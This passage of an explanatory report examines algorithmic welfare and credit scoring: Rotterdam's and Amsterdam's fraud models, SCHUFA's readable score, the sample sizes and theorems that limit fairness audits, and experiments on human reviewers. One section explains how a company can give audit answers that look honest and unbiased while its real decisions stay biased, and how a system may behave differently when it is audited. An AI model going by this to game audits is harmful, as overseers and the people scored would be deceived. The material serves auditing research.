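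The reporters found that the city fed hundreds of details about each recipient into the model, including age, sex and marital status. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* also lists addresses, mental health history and hobbies. The model used these details to calculate a single fraud score for each of roughly 30,000 people, and officials considered the scores when choosing whom to investigate. It is hard to see how hobbies could be evidence of fraud, but a caseworker who received only the score would not have known that the model had used them.

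With the model, the reporters could change one detail about a person at a time, whereas ProPublica had to compare different defendants and adjust for their differences. According to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism and republished the WIRED story, the reporters rebuilt and tested the system and concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Lighthouse Reports also found bias against parents and non-native Dutch speakers.

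The model also seems to have performed poorly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom the reporters consulted, called its results essentially "random guessing", according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). If this one expert's judgment is right, Rotterdam could not defend the unequal treatment by arguing that the model helped catch more fraud.

The city's staff had missed the bias because, as Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Government-backed auditors found that recipients could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so they were in no position to notice the bias either. The auditors also found that some of the algorithm's data risked biased results. The city paused the model in 2021 after that audit, the Pulitzer Center reports. Later accounts credit the journalists with forcing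 the suspension, but they did not publish their investigation until 2023.

Some descriptions also exaggerate what the score did. The city scored tens of thousands of people and used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, instead says the model was used "to deny tens of thousands of people welfare benefits". An investigation can lead to someone losing their benefits, but an official has to make that decision. Nobody could tell from the model and its training data how often investigators questioned a high score, or whether they looked harder for faults in the people who had one.

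### Amsterdam: fairness testing before and during use

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it designed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for further investigation. The city began the work in 2019 and wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. When reporters requested the documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately.

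Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would then check whether the application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and someone in another department would make the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions intended to prevent automation bias.

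The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary practice. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect migrants, the model could learn to flag migrants more often, even if nationality was not an input.

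Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model by four measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flagged applicants flagged wrongly | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
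| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants did worse on the second, which resembles the one Northpointe relied on. Amsterdam chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

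The data scientists tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between foreign nationality and errors, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

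The city's Participation Council, whose members included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to use fewer variables but in March 2022 still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal averages for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes.

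Amsterdam then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time it was biased in the opposite direction. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias".

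Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Part of it could be chance, since only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants received a wrongful flag. The measure also depends on the staff who decided which flags were wrong, and their judgments may have been biased.

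Sources disagree about when the pilot ran and how it worked. The register dates it from April to July 2023, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. More importantly, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the usual screening. The register supports the second account, since it describes only flagged applications going to enforcement staff, although other employees could still refer an unflagged one. Without parallel human screening, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance.

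The city's overseers caught the returning bias because they had decided in advance what to measure, but they missed a bias they had not thought to look for. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that the reweighting widened this gap. Amsterdam later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

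When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the definitions of bias at once, but improving a poor model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The newsroom also had to rely on Amsterdam for its figures. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

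Smart Check cost about €500,000, by the city's rough estimate, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. When the city ended it, the decision returned to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

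### SCHUFA and the case for readable scores

Rudin concludes more radically from COMPAS that courts should not use secret or needlessly complex scores at all. She and other researchers showed that three short rules could predict rearrest in the Broward data about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. A judge can apply them in seconds, and a defendant can spot a mistake in the number of offences. Secrecy and complexity conceal such errors, which is hard to justify if they add no accuracy.

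This argument is strongest for records that fit into a table, such as age and previous convictions, and it has to be tested for each use. It also doesn't show whether the rules are fair. One of Rudin's rules classes a 19-year-old man as a future offender because of his age and sex, even if he has no previous offences.

In March 2026, SCHUFA, the credit agency in the 2023 ruling on automated decisions, introduced a credit score based on 12 criteria, down from roughly 100. The agency holds data on about 68 million people and describes the new score as the world's first completely transparent credit score. The score ranges from 100 to 999 points. Consumers can add up the points themselves, and banks see the same number as the customer.

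SCHUFA explains that a customer's oldest credit card earns 0 points if held for less than six months, rising to 81 points after 15 years. Customers can get up to 117 more points for a year without enquiries or transactions concerning new current accounts and credit cards, and they get the minimum if there were three or more. A customer can therefore work out how many points they might lose by applying for another card without asking SCHUFA to run a query, whereas testing Rotterdam's score in this way took a freedom-of-information dispute.

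Scoring rules can be unfair even when they are published. According to Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publisher, SCHUFA says age is not one of its criteria, but a customer who got a first credit card at 18 can't earn all 81 points before turning 33. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a 22-year-old who objected that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as risk factors. Others complained that they lost points for moving home or switching to a cheaper bank account.

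SCHUFA could reply that short histories do predict missed payments. It explains the credit card rule by saying that only time can show whether someone handles a card responsibly. An applicant can read this reason but would need repayment data to test it. Even if the rule is accurate, people may disagree about whether a lender should penalize a careful customer for being young. Because they can read the rule, they can argue about it specifically, which the defendants in Broward could not do.

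Some customers found even the new score hard to follow. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts could not understand why he had only 695 points. Another wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, and learned he would first have to pay for an official certificate. The federation selected especially striking cases from advice centres between March and May 2026, and warns that they can't show how common such problems are.

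Banks can also buy more than the readable score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found that SCHUFA had offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Lenders were requesting it about 300 times a week. Some large customers could also get extra information from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new score would replace six older industry-specific scores by the end of 2028.

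Banks have a reasonable case for using more than one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) points out that a bank would be foolish to assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. This justifies using different criteria for mortgages, but it doesn't justify leaving customers unable to read them. A customer who checks the public score before applying for a mortgage may be looking at a different score from the one the bank will use.

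German law gives only limited help with the scores that remain hidden. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned rulings against SCHUFA in four cases about its older scoring method and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a critical commentary, Hubrig (2026) explains that people can generally demand details of the calculation and weighting only once a score has noticeably affected a contract. But the court made that effect easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses the contract soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason.

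Hubrig objects that people should be able to examine a score before it harms them. A new section of Germany's data protection law, in force since 20 November 2026, sets specific rules for scoring. The consumer federation expects it to strengthen people's rights, but questions whether it will reliably cover every credit score that companies buy from outside providers.

### How typical these cases are

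These cases are not a random sample of scoring systems. ProPublica chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and Rotterdam's training data reached reporters by mistake. Amsterdam had made an unusual effort to be fair and was unusually willing to share its work. Elsewhere, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material.

Disclosures can also leave out the most useful details. In 2024, in response to a freedom-of-information request, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions released an internal fairness analysis of a model that flags possible benefit fraud. The analysis found significant disparities by characteristics including age and nationality, but the department withheld details of which groups the model wrongly selected more often.

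The way these cases were selected could make scoring systems in general seem worse or better than they are. Reporters look for systems they already suspect, while agencies with something to hide can refuse access. The cases prove that serious faults can survive ordinary human oversight, but not how often this happens.

Public registers could provide a more representative sample, although agencies write their own entries. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do.

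## Theory of what an auditor can learn from outputs alone

The reporters who examined Rotterdam's fraud score had a copy of the model. Most outside auditors can at best query the model, and often they have only logged decisions. From enough outputs, they can fairly easily detect a large difference between large groups. Detecting small differences takes far more data, and detecting unfairness to one particular person can take an impractical amount of searching.

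### How many people an auditor needs

Suppose a bank refuses 20 percent of applicants from one group and 25 percent from another. An auditor who looked at a few dozen people from each group could easily miss the gap, or find one in the opposite direction by chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number needed. When both groups are the same size, it comes to:

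people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent if there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (80 percent *power*). For rates of 20 and 25 percent, the auditor needs about 1,090 people per group, or 2,180 in all.

The size of the gap matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 22.5 percent would take about 4,200 people per group. ProPublica found a much larger gap in false alarm rates, 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, and about 70 non-reoffenders from each group would have given the same chance of detecting it.

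Small subgroups are much harder to audit. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, so migrant women in a single postal code, one of the groups Hans de Zwart was worried about, could have made up only a small part of it. A large comparison group doesn't help enough, because even an auditor who knew that the bank refused exactly 20 percent of everyone else would need about 590 members of the subgroup to detect a refusal rate of 25 percent.

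Measures that depend on what people later do require still more data. If half of each group reoffends, only the other half can produce false alarms, so the auditor needs twice as many people to compare false alarm rates of 20 and 25 percent. *KAISEN* (2026), which concerns models that predict clinical risk, simulated tests for a gap of 5 percentage points in *equalised odds*, a measure that covers both correct flags and false alarms. The tests detected the gap 73 percent of the time with 8,000 people per group and 88 percent of the time with 12,000. Every subgroup in the *KAISEN* benchmark had fewer than 8,000 people.

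If a group is too small, no result from it could be convincing evidence of discrimination. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated these limits for differences in refusal rates. If a system refuses 30 percent of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals before their test indicates discrimination. If it refuses 90 percent, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. A group of 10 would be too small in that case, because a system that refused 90 percent of people regardless of group would refuse all 10 about 35 percent of the time.

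Query access only partly solves this problem. An auditor can invent thousands of applicants from a small group, but their refusal rate reflects the group's real one only if they resemble the real applicants, in the right proportions. Invented applicants also have no real outcomes, such as repaying a loan or committing a crime, so an auditor can't use them to measure how often the score is wrong.

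### Why a gap does not identify a victim

Suppose the auditor finds that the bank refused 200 of 1,000 applicants from the first group and 250 of 1,000 from the second. The second group had 50 more refusals, but the auditor can't tell from these counts which applicants the bank wronged, or how many. The bank may have wrongly refused 100 people in the second group and wrongly approved 50 others. If applicants in the second group had larger debts, it may have wronged nobody.

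The absence of a gap doesn't show whether individuals were treated fairly either. The bank that refused Ben and approved Ana had equal approval rates in both towns. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) therefore rejects equal rates as a sufficient general notion of fairness and proposes a limit on how differently a system may treat similar people.

An overseer who sees one case at a time can't see a gap, because a gap is a difference between two rates and a single case has no rate. A refusal from the second group is only 1.25 times as likely if the bank refuses 25 percent of that group as if it refuses 20 percent, so an overseer who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the higher one at 56 percent. At ten applicants a day from each group, the overseer would need 109 working days to see enough people for the auditor's test, and would have to keep a tally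 by group throughout. Better training would not change these numbers, so detecting a gap requires someone who sees the pooled records.

### Ten billion profiles

To check whether the bank treated Ben fairly, an auditor can use queries to look for a similar person with a better result. But if a score uses ten features and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion possible profiles. Checking Ben against all of them at 1,000 queries a second would take about 116 days.

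The auditor could save the results and reuse them for the next applicant, but only until the bank changed its model. Adding features quickly makes the search impractical. Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 inputs, and if each had ten possible values, the same search would take more than 31,000 years.

Checking only Ben's closest neighbours is much faster. There are 3,735 profiles that differ from his in one or two features, and the auditor could query them all in under four seconds. But this search could miss the clearest sign of unfair treatment, which might be a profile that differs slightly in each of three features. A guided search, such as the one Biewer and colleagues use in their monitor, falls between these extremes.

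### What the theorems allow

Mathematicians have found ways to test a whole system with far fewer queries, by accepting a weaker answer. Individual fairness often takes the form of a *Lipschitz* condition, under which the output may change by no more than a fixed amount for each unit of difference between two people. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) proves that the number of queries needed to test this condition grows only in proportion to

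n × log k / ε

where n is the number of features and k is the number of values each can take. The tolerance ε is the share of outputs that someone would have to change to make the score comply everywhere. With ten features, ten values and a tolerance of 1 percent, the expression comes to about 3,300 (using logarithms to base 2), which the auditor must multiply by a constant. Even if the constant were 100, the test would take less than six minutes at 1,000 queries a second.

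But the test only distinguishes a score that complies everywhere from one that would need changes to at least 1 percent of its outputs, or 100 million out of 10 billion. A score could break the rule for millions of profiles, including Ben's, and still pass.

The theorem also gives every profile equal weight, although most combinations of features match no real person. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) extends such results to populations whose features are independent, an assumption that fits income and debt poorly. It also cites a proof about testing a related property, that the output never falls when a feature rises. If the auditor knows the population only through random samples, the number of queries needed for this test can double with every added feature.

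Group gaps are easier to estimate. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses random sampling as its baseline, which requires a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is now the acceptable error in the estimated gap. For an error of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000. An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can sometimes manage with far fewer queries. For certain linear models and well-behaved populations, the number grows with d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features. With ten features and the same error, that is about 66 using a base-2 logarithm. Both figures leave out constants, but the advantage grows rapidly as the acceptable error shrinks.

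This advantage depends on knowing the model family, which a company may keep secret. Rudin's team had to infer even the general form of the COMPAS formula.

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) finds that, under its assumptions, an auditor needs a number of queries proportional to about 1/ε to estimate individual fairness and 1/ε² to estimate group fairness. By this measure, individual fairness is easier to estimate, but the estimate describes the whole population. An auditor would learn how common unequal treatment is, but not whether a particular person experienced it.

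*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a company that plans to replace its model during an audit. The auditor has to estimate the gap and also find a permitted replacement that would have the same gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of samples any auditor needs for this grows at least in proportion to D/ε², where D measures how many different ways the permitted models could treat the two groups. If the permitted models are flexible enough to fit every possible pattern of decisions for any number of people, no amount of data is sufficient. An auditor who doesn't have to find a replacement can still measure the gap in a very flexible model's decisions by random sampling.

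In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study an auditor who can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. They answer a question that Yan and Zhang left open by relating the number of queries to a measure of how finely the possible models can distinguish people in different groups. They also find a trade-off between reliable auditing and keeping the model confidential. A company that worries about competitors copying its scoring system therefore has a reason to limit queries, even if it has no unfairness to hide.

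A lower bound of this kind is a strong result because it rules out every more efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet. But it holds only under its assumptions and usually describes the hardest case in a family of models, so it can't show whether a particular bank's score is nearly that hard to audit, or how many of the scores in use are unfair. Finding that out requires measurements of real systems, such as those of COMPAS and Smart Check.

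### The case for more than query access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside a system. It calls query access *black-box*, full access to the model *white-box*, and limited access to its workings *grey-box*. A separate category, *outside-the-box* access, covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

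They argue against relying on queries because there are too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they miss unusual failures. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a bank runs a filter that rejects some applications before the main model scores them, an outsider sees only the combined result. Queries may also reveal a fault but not its cause. An auditor could have found Smart Check's bias by querying it, but would have needed the training data to investigate whether the caseworkers' subjective labels were responsible.

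A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions, but those assumptions can be mild. To estimate a group gap with a known margin of error, an auditor needs a random sample and honest answers. To be sure that a score with hundreds of inputs never differs greatly between similar people, the auditor would need to assume a great deal about the model or look inside it.

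Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence comes from image and language models, where researchers with full access find harmful inputs more efficiently. This evidence applies less directly to a credit score with a dozen inputs. They also acknowledge that how to analyze large models thoroughly is still an unsolved problem, even with full access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Queries work on any kind of model and show what the actual system does, whereas an auditor who received only the model file might never learn about a filter in front of it. The two papers are compatible, since query access can be necessary without being enough.

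*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how much each resource helps by training programs to audit other models and varying what the programs could see. For estimating a gap between groups, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditing program was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. For detecting dishonest answers, programs that saw only the model's decisions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made. Access to the underlying scores and internal calculations helped, though some further layers of access added little.

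Those two tests used small models with five input features and artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real credit score. The contrast between the results can still help a regulator decide what to demand from a bank. If the regulator trusts the bank's answers and wants to know its refusal rates, it should ask for more data, but if it doubts the answers, it needs another way to check them.

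Companies resist opening their models because they fear leaks, and Casper and colleagues describe several intermediate arrangements. Auditors could run almost any analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the model. They could also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the company run them on the real model and data. For full access, they could work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality duties and rules on conflicts of interest, which already apply to financial auditors, would discourage leaks.

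Amsterdam's arrangement with the reporters was a simple version of this, but the reporters had to trust the city to run their tests correctly. Auditors who run the analysis themselves on the company's servers don't have to trust the company as much.

For the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access beyond queries as "highly limited" and notes that developers still decide what access outsiders get. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires otherwise.

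### Explanations produced after the decision

A company could instead keep its model closed and attach an explanation to each decision. For a complex model, the explanation usually comes from a separate method that approximates how the model treats cases similar to the applicant's. This approximation can be accurate for one applicant and wrong for the next.

Suppose a lender offers small loans only to people who earn between €20,000 and €40,000, and refuses one applicant with €19,000 and another with €41,000. The explanation "a higher income would help" is right for the first applicant and wrong for the second. An explanation method could give each applicant a separate rule that holds only for people with nearly the same income. Both rules would be accurate, but neither would reveal much about how the lender treats anyone else.

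*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much data an auditor needs to check explanations of individual decisions. It treats each explanation as a simple rule and a region, the set of similar people to whom the rule is supposed to apply. The auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how often the rules fail to match the model. The paper proves that the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region covers one person in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 people will contain, on average, one person from it, which is far too few to test the rule.

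They also construct an example in which any explanation based on a straight-line rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region it applies to or applies to no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in 19,683 with ten features and less than one in a billion with 20.

The example is artificial, and they expect explanations to be easier to check for tabular data with few features, which many credit scores use. Their theorem also assumes the auditor receives a random sample, whereas someone with query access could invent people inside Ben's region and test the rule directly. The result is most discouraging for a consumer group that collects refused applicants' letters, because the group cannot query the model.

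Explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs if the auditor has reason to trust them. *XAudit* (2022) found a significant reduction on average, although the theoretical worst cases were much less encouraging and the benefit varied widely between types of explanation. It left approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, but an auditor of a closed model has to worry about both.

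Even an accurate explanation can leave out the unequal treatment, for example if it varies only Ben's income. Published rules like SCHUFA's avoid the problem of approximation because the score is calculated directly from them.

### A scheduled test and a live decision

All these calculations assume that an auditor sees the same outputs that real people get. But a system may behave differently when its operator knows about the audit. An auditor might hope to notice this by knowing in advance how a plausible model would behave.

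Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this hope fails if the company has the same knowledge. In their theorem, the auditor has a set of models that would be plausible for the task. The auditor considers the company honest if its answers fit a model in the set, and fair if they show no gap between groups. The theorem assumes that:

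- the company's real model is in the set;
- at least one model in the set has no gap;
- the company knows which models are in the set, and receives all the auditor's queries at once.

Under these assumptions, the company can always appear both honest and fair, however large the gap in its real decisions, because the second assumption guarantees that some set of answers would pass both checks. An auditor who relies on a public dataset to decide what is plausible therefore has little protection against false answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend using evidence the company has not seen, such as a private collection of cases with known correct answers, which makes detection more likely but not certain.

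Even an honest audit can soon be out of date. Yan and Zhang give an example in which an auditor samples half of a group and estimates the gap accurately. The company then switches to a model that gives the same answers for everyone in the sample but different answers for the rest, which can change the gap by as much as 50 percentage points. The example requires an extremely flexible model, but any routine update could cause smaller changes of the same kind.

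Checking live decisions differs from running a scheduled test more often. A test shows how a system handled a chosen sample on a particular day. A live check examines the output that a bank is about to use for an applicant, so nobody has to infer from a sample how the system treats real applicants. It only has to cover the people who apply, and it still applies after the bank updates its model.

A live check can't replace the large sample, because a series of consistent individual decisions doesn't show that two groups have equal refusal rates. Comparing Ben with an invented counterpart also requires querying the system, and the comparison is valid only if the system scores the counterpart as it would score a real applicant. An overseer outside the bank would have to trust that it does or verify this by other means, such as cryptographic proofs that the bank used the same model for both.

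## Controlled experiments with people who review scores

A warning about an unfair decision is useful only if the person who receives it responds sensibly. Researchers can test this by planting errors or bias in a system's outputs, varying what reviewers see, and measuring whether they reject the flawed outputs.

### Catching errors or just objecting more often

An overseer who rejected every output would catch every bad one but would be useless. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore propose studying oversight with *signal detection theory*, a framework from psychology. It separates *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell bad outputs from good ones, from *response bias*, how readily they report an error on the same evidence.

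Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 loan decisions, 100 of them bad, and two reviewers check them all:

| | Cautious reviewer | Eager reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions rejected | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Good decisions rejected | 180 of 900 | 342 of 900 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 28% | 20% |

The eager reviewer catches more errors and could easily pass for the better overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"):

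d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of good ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. The cautious reviewer's d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or 1.37, and the eager reviewer's is 1.036 + 0.305, or 1.34. Someone who guessed would score 0. The two reviewers are almost equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones, but the eager one needs less evidence before objecting.

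Neither is necessarily better than having no reviewer. If each rejection reverses a decision, the cautious reviewer leaves 30 bad decisions in place and reverses 180 good ones, so the bank ends up with 210 wrong decisions instead of 100. Skilled reviewers can still do harm when good outputs greatly outnumber bad ones.

How readily a reviewer should object also depends on what each mistake costs. Leaving aside any separate value placed on correct decisions, the paper's formula for the best threshold comes to:

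threshold = (good outputs / bad outputs) × (cost of rejecting a good output / cost of missing a bad one)

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be under a bad decision than under a good one before a reviewer should object. The bank has nine good decisions for every bad one. If missing a bad decision is as harmful as objecting to a good one, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least nine times more likely under a bad decision. If missing a bad decision is nine times as harmful, any evidence that points towards an error is enough.

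Some measures meant to improve oversight may change only a reviewer's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that efforts to prevent automation bias can lead people to discount a system's outputs too much. Such training could turn the cautious reviewer into the eager one, and an employer who counted only the errors caught would think it had worked. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that experiments often report accuracy and agreement with the AI but not whether the screen's design has shifted the reviewer's threshold.

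To become more sensitive, reviewers need to get better evidence or make better use of what they have. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and say that poor attention, motivation or training can impair this search. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper on two online experiments, reports that both the information people received beforehand and the way the screen presented information during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors.

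Employers could measure sensitivity by planting errors, as the EDPS recommends, but they would need to plant many. If a reviewer catches all five planted errors, the formula gives an infinite d′. The usual correction adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, which makes the share caught 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent. If the reviewer misses one, the corrected share is 75 percent and d′ is about 0.7 lower, roughly half the sensitivity of either reviewer at the bank. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum write that regulators therefore face a dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and testing people in all the settings where they oversee AI, which takes considerable resources.

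It is harder to deliberately include unfair scores in an experiment than inaccurate ones, because researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who objected to Ben's refusal would have been right under individual fairness, but would have raised a false alarm if fairness only meant equal approval rates in the two towns.

### Hiring and lending with a biased recommender

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2024.

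The applicants were 528 members of the public who had played games that stood in for a job and a loan. In the job game, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the loan game, they received 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

The team used these results to train software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

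Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair software, and 477 saw recommendations from the generic software. The researchers paid recruiters according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved and bankers according to how much a chosen applicant repaid.

The bias was easy to see. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade beside each characteristic, so a man could have two plus signs next to his gender and a woman two minus signs. A supervisor with an opaque score would have much less evidence of bias.

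Even so, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic one, and they hardly followed either. When the software rated one applicant as far better than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The Commission has described this result in two different ways. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas its later article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that they were just as likely to follow either kind. Someone who read only the later article could think that the professionals deferred to biased software.

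The software influenced the professionals only weakly, but it still changed whom they chose. Without it, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The group with the fair software showed no preference for women. The ECAI paper reports that the group with the generic software discriminated against women, and that Italians also did worse.

The Commission's fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less consistent about gender. Its summary repeats that the generic software introduced a bias against women, but its detailed results describe both versions as reducing discrimination against men, with a reversal into bias against women among male professionals. The generic software clearly shifted choices towards men, but it is less certain that the group as a whole ended up favouring them over women.

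German professionals' choices remained biased against Italians even when they used fair software, which ignored nationality. The ECAI paper concludes that overseers overrode fair advice partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

This conclusion needs some qualification, because although the fair software failed to remove people's existing prejudices, it did not appear to make them worse. Before making any choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. These preferences predicted their choices about as strongly without software as with either version. The researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use a neutral recommendation as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

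The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Those who reported relying on the software were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who did not. Despite the warning, professionals who used the generic version rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair version. An employer could therefore learn very little about overseers' reliance on a score by surveying them.

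Because the researchers controlled which software each group saw, they can attribute the differences between groups to the software with some confidence. It is much less clear that professionals would behave this way at work. In the experiment, the professionals' choices were no better than random, with or without the software. Bankers with the generic version earned 110 points per choice and would have earned 120 by following it. But lending experience may not help anyone use a stranger's age and income to guess how much of a €4.30 loan the stranger will repay. The experiment therefore shows what happens when overseers have almost no sensitivity. A loan officer with bank statements and time to make a phone call might do better.

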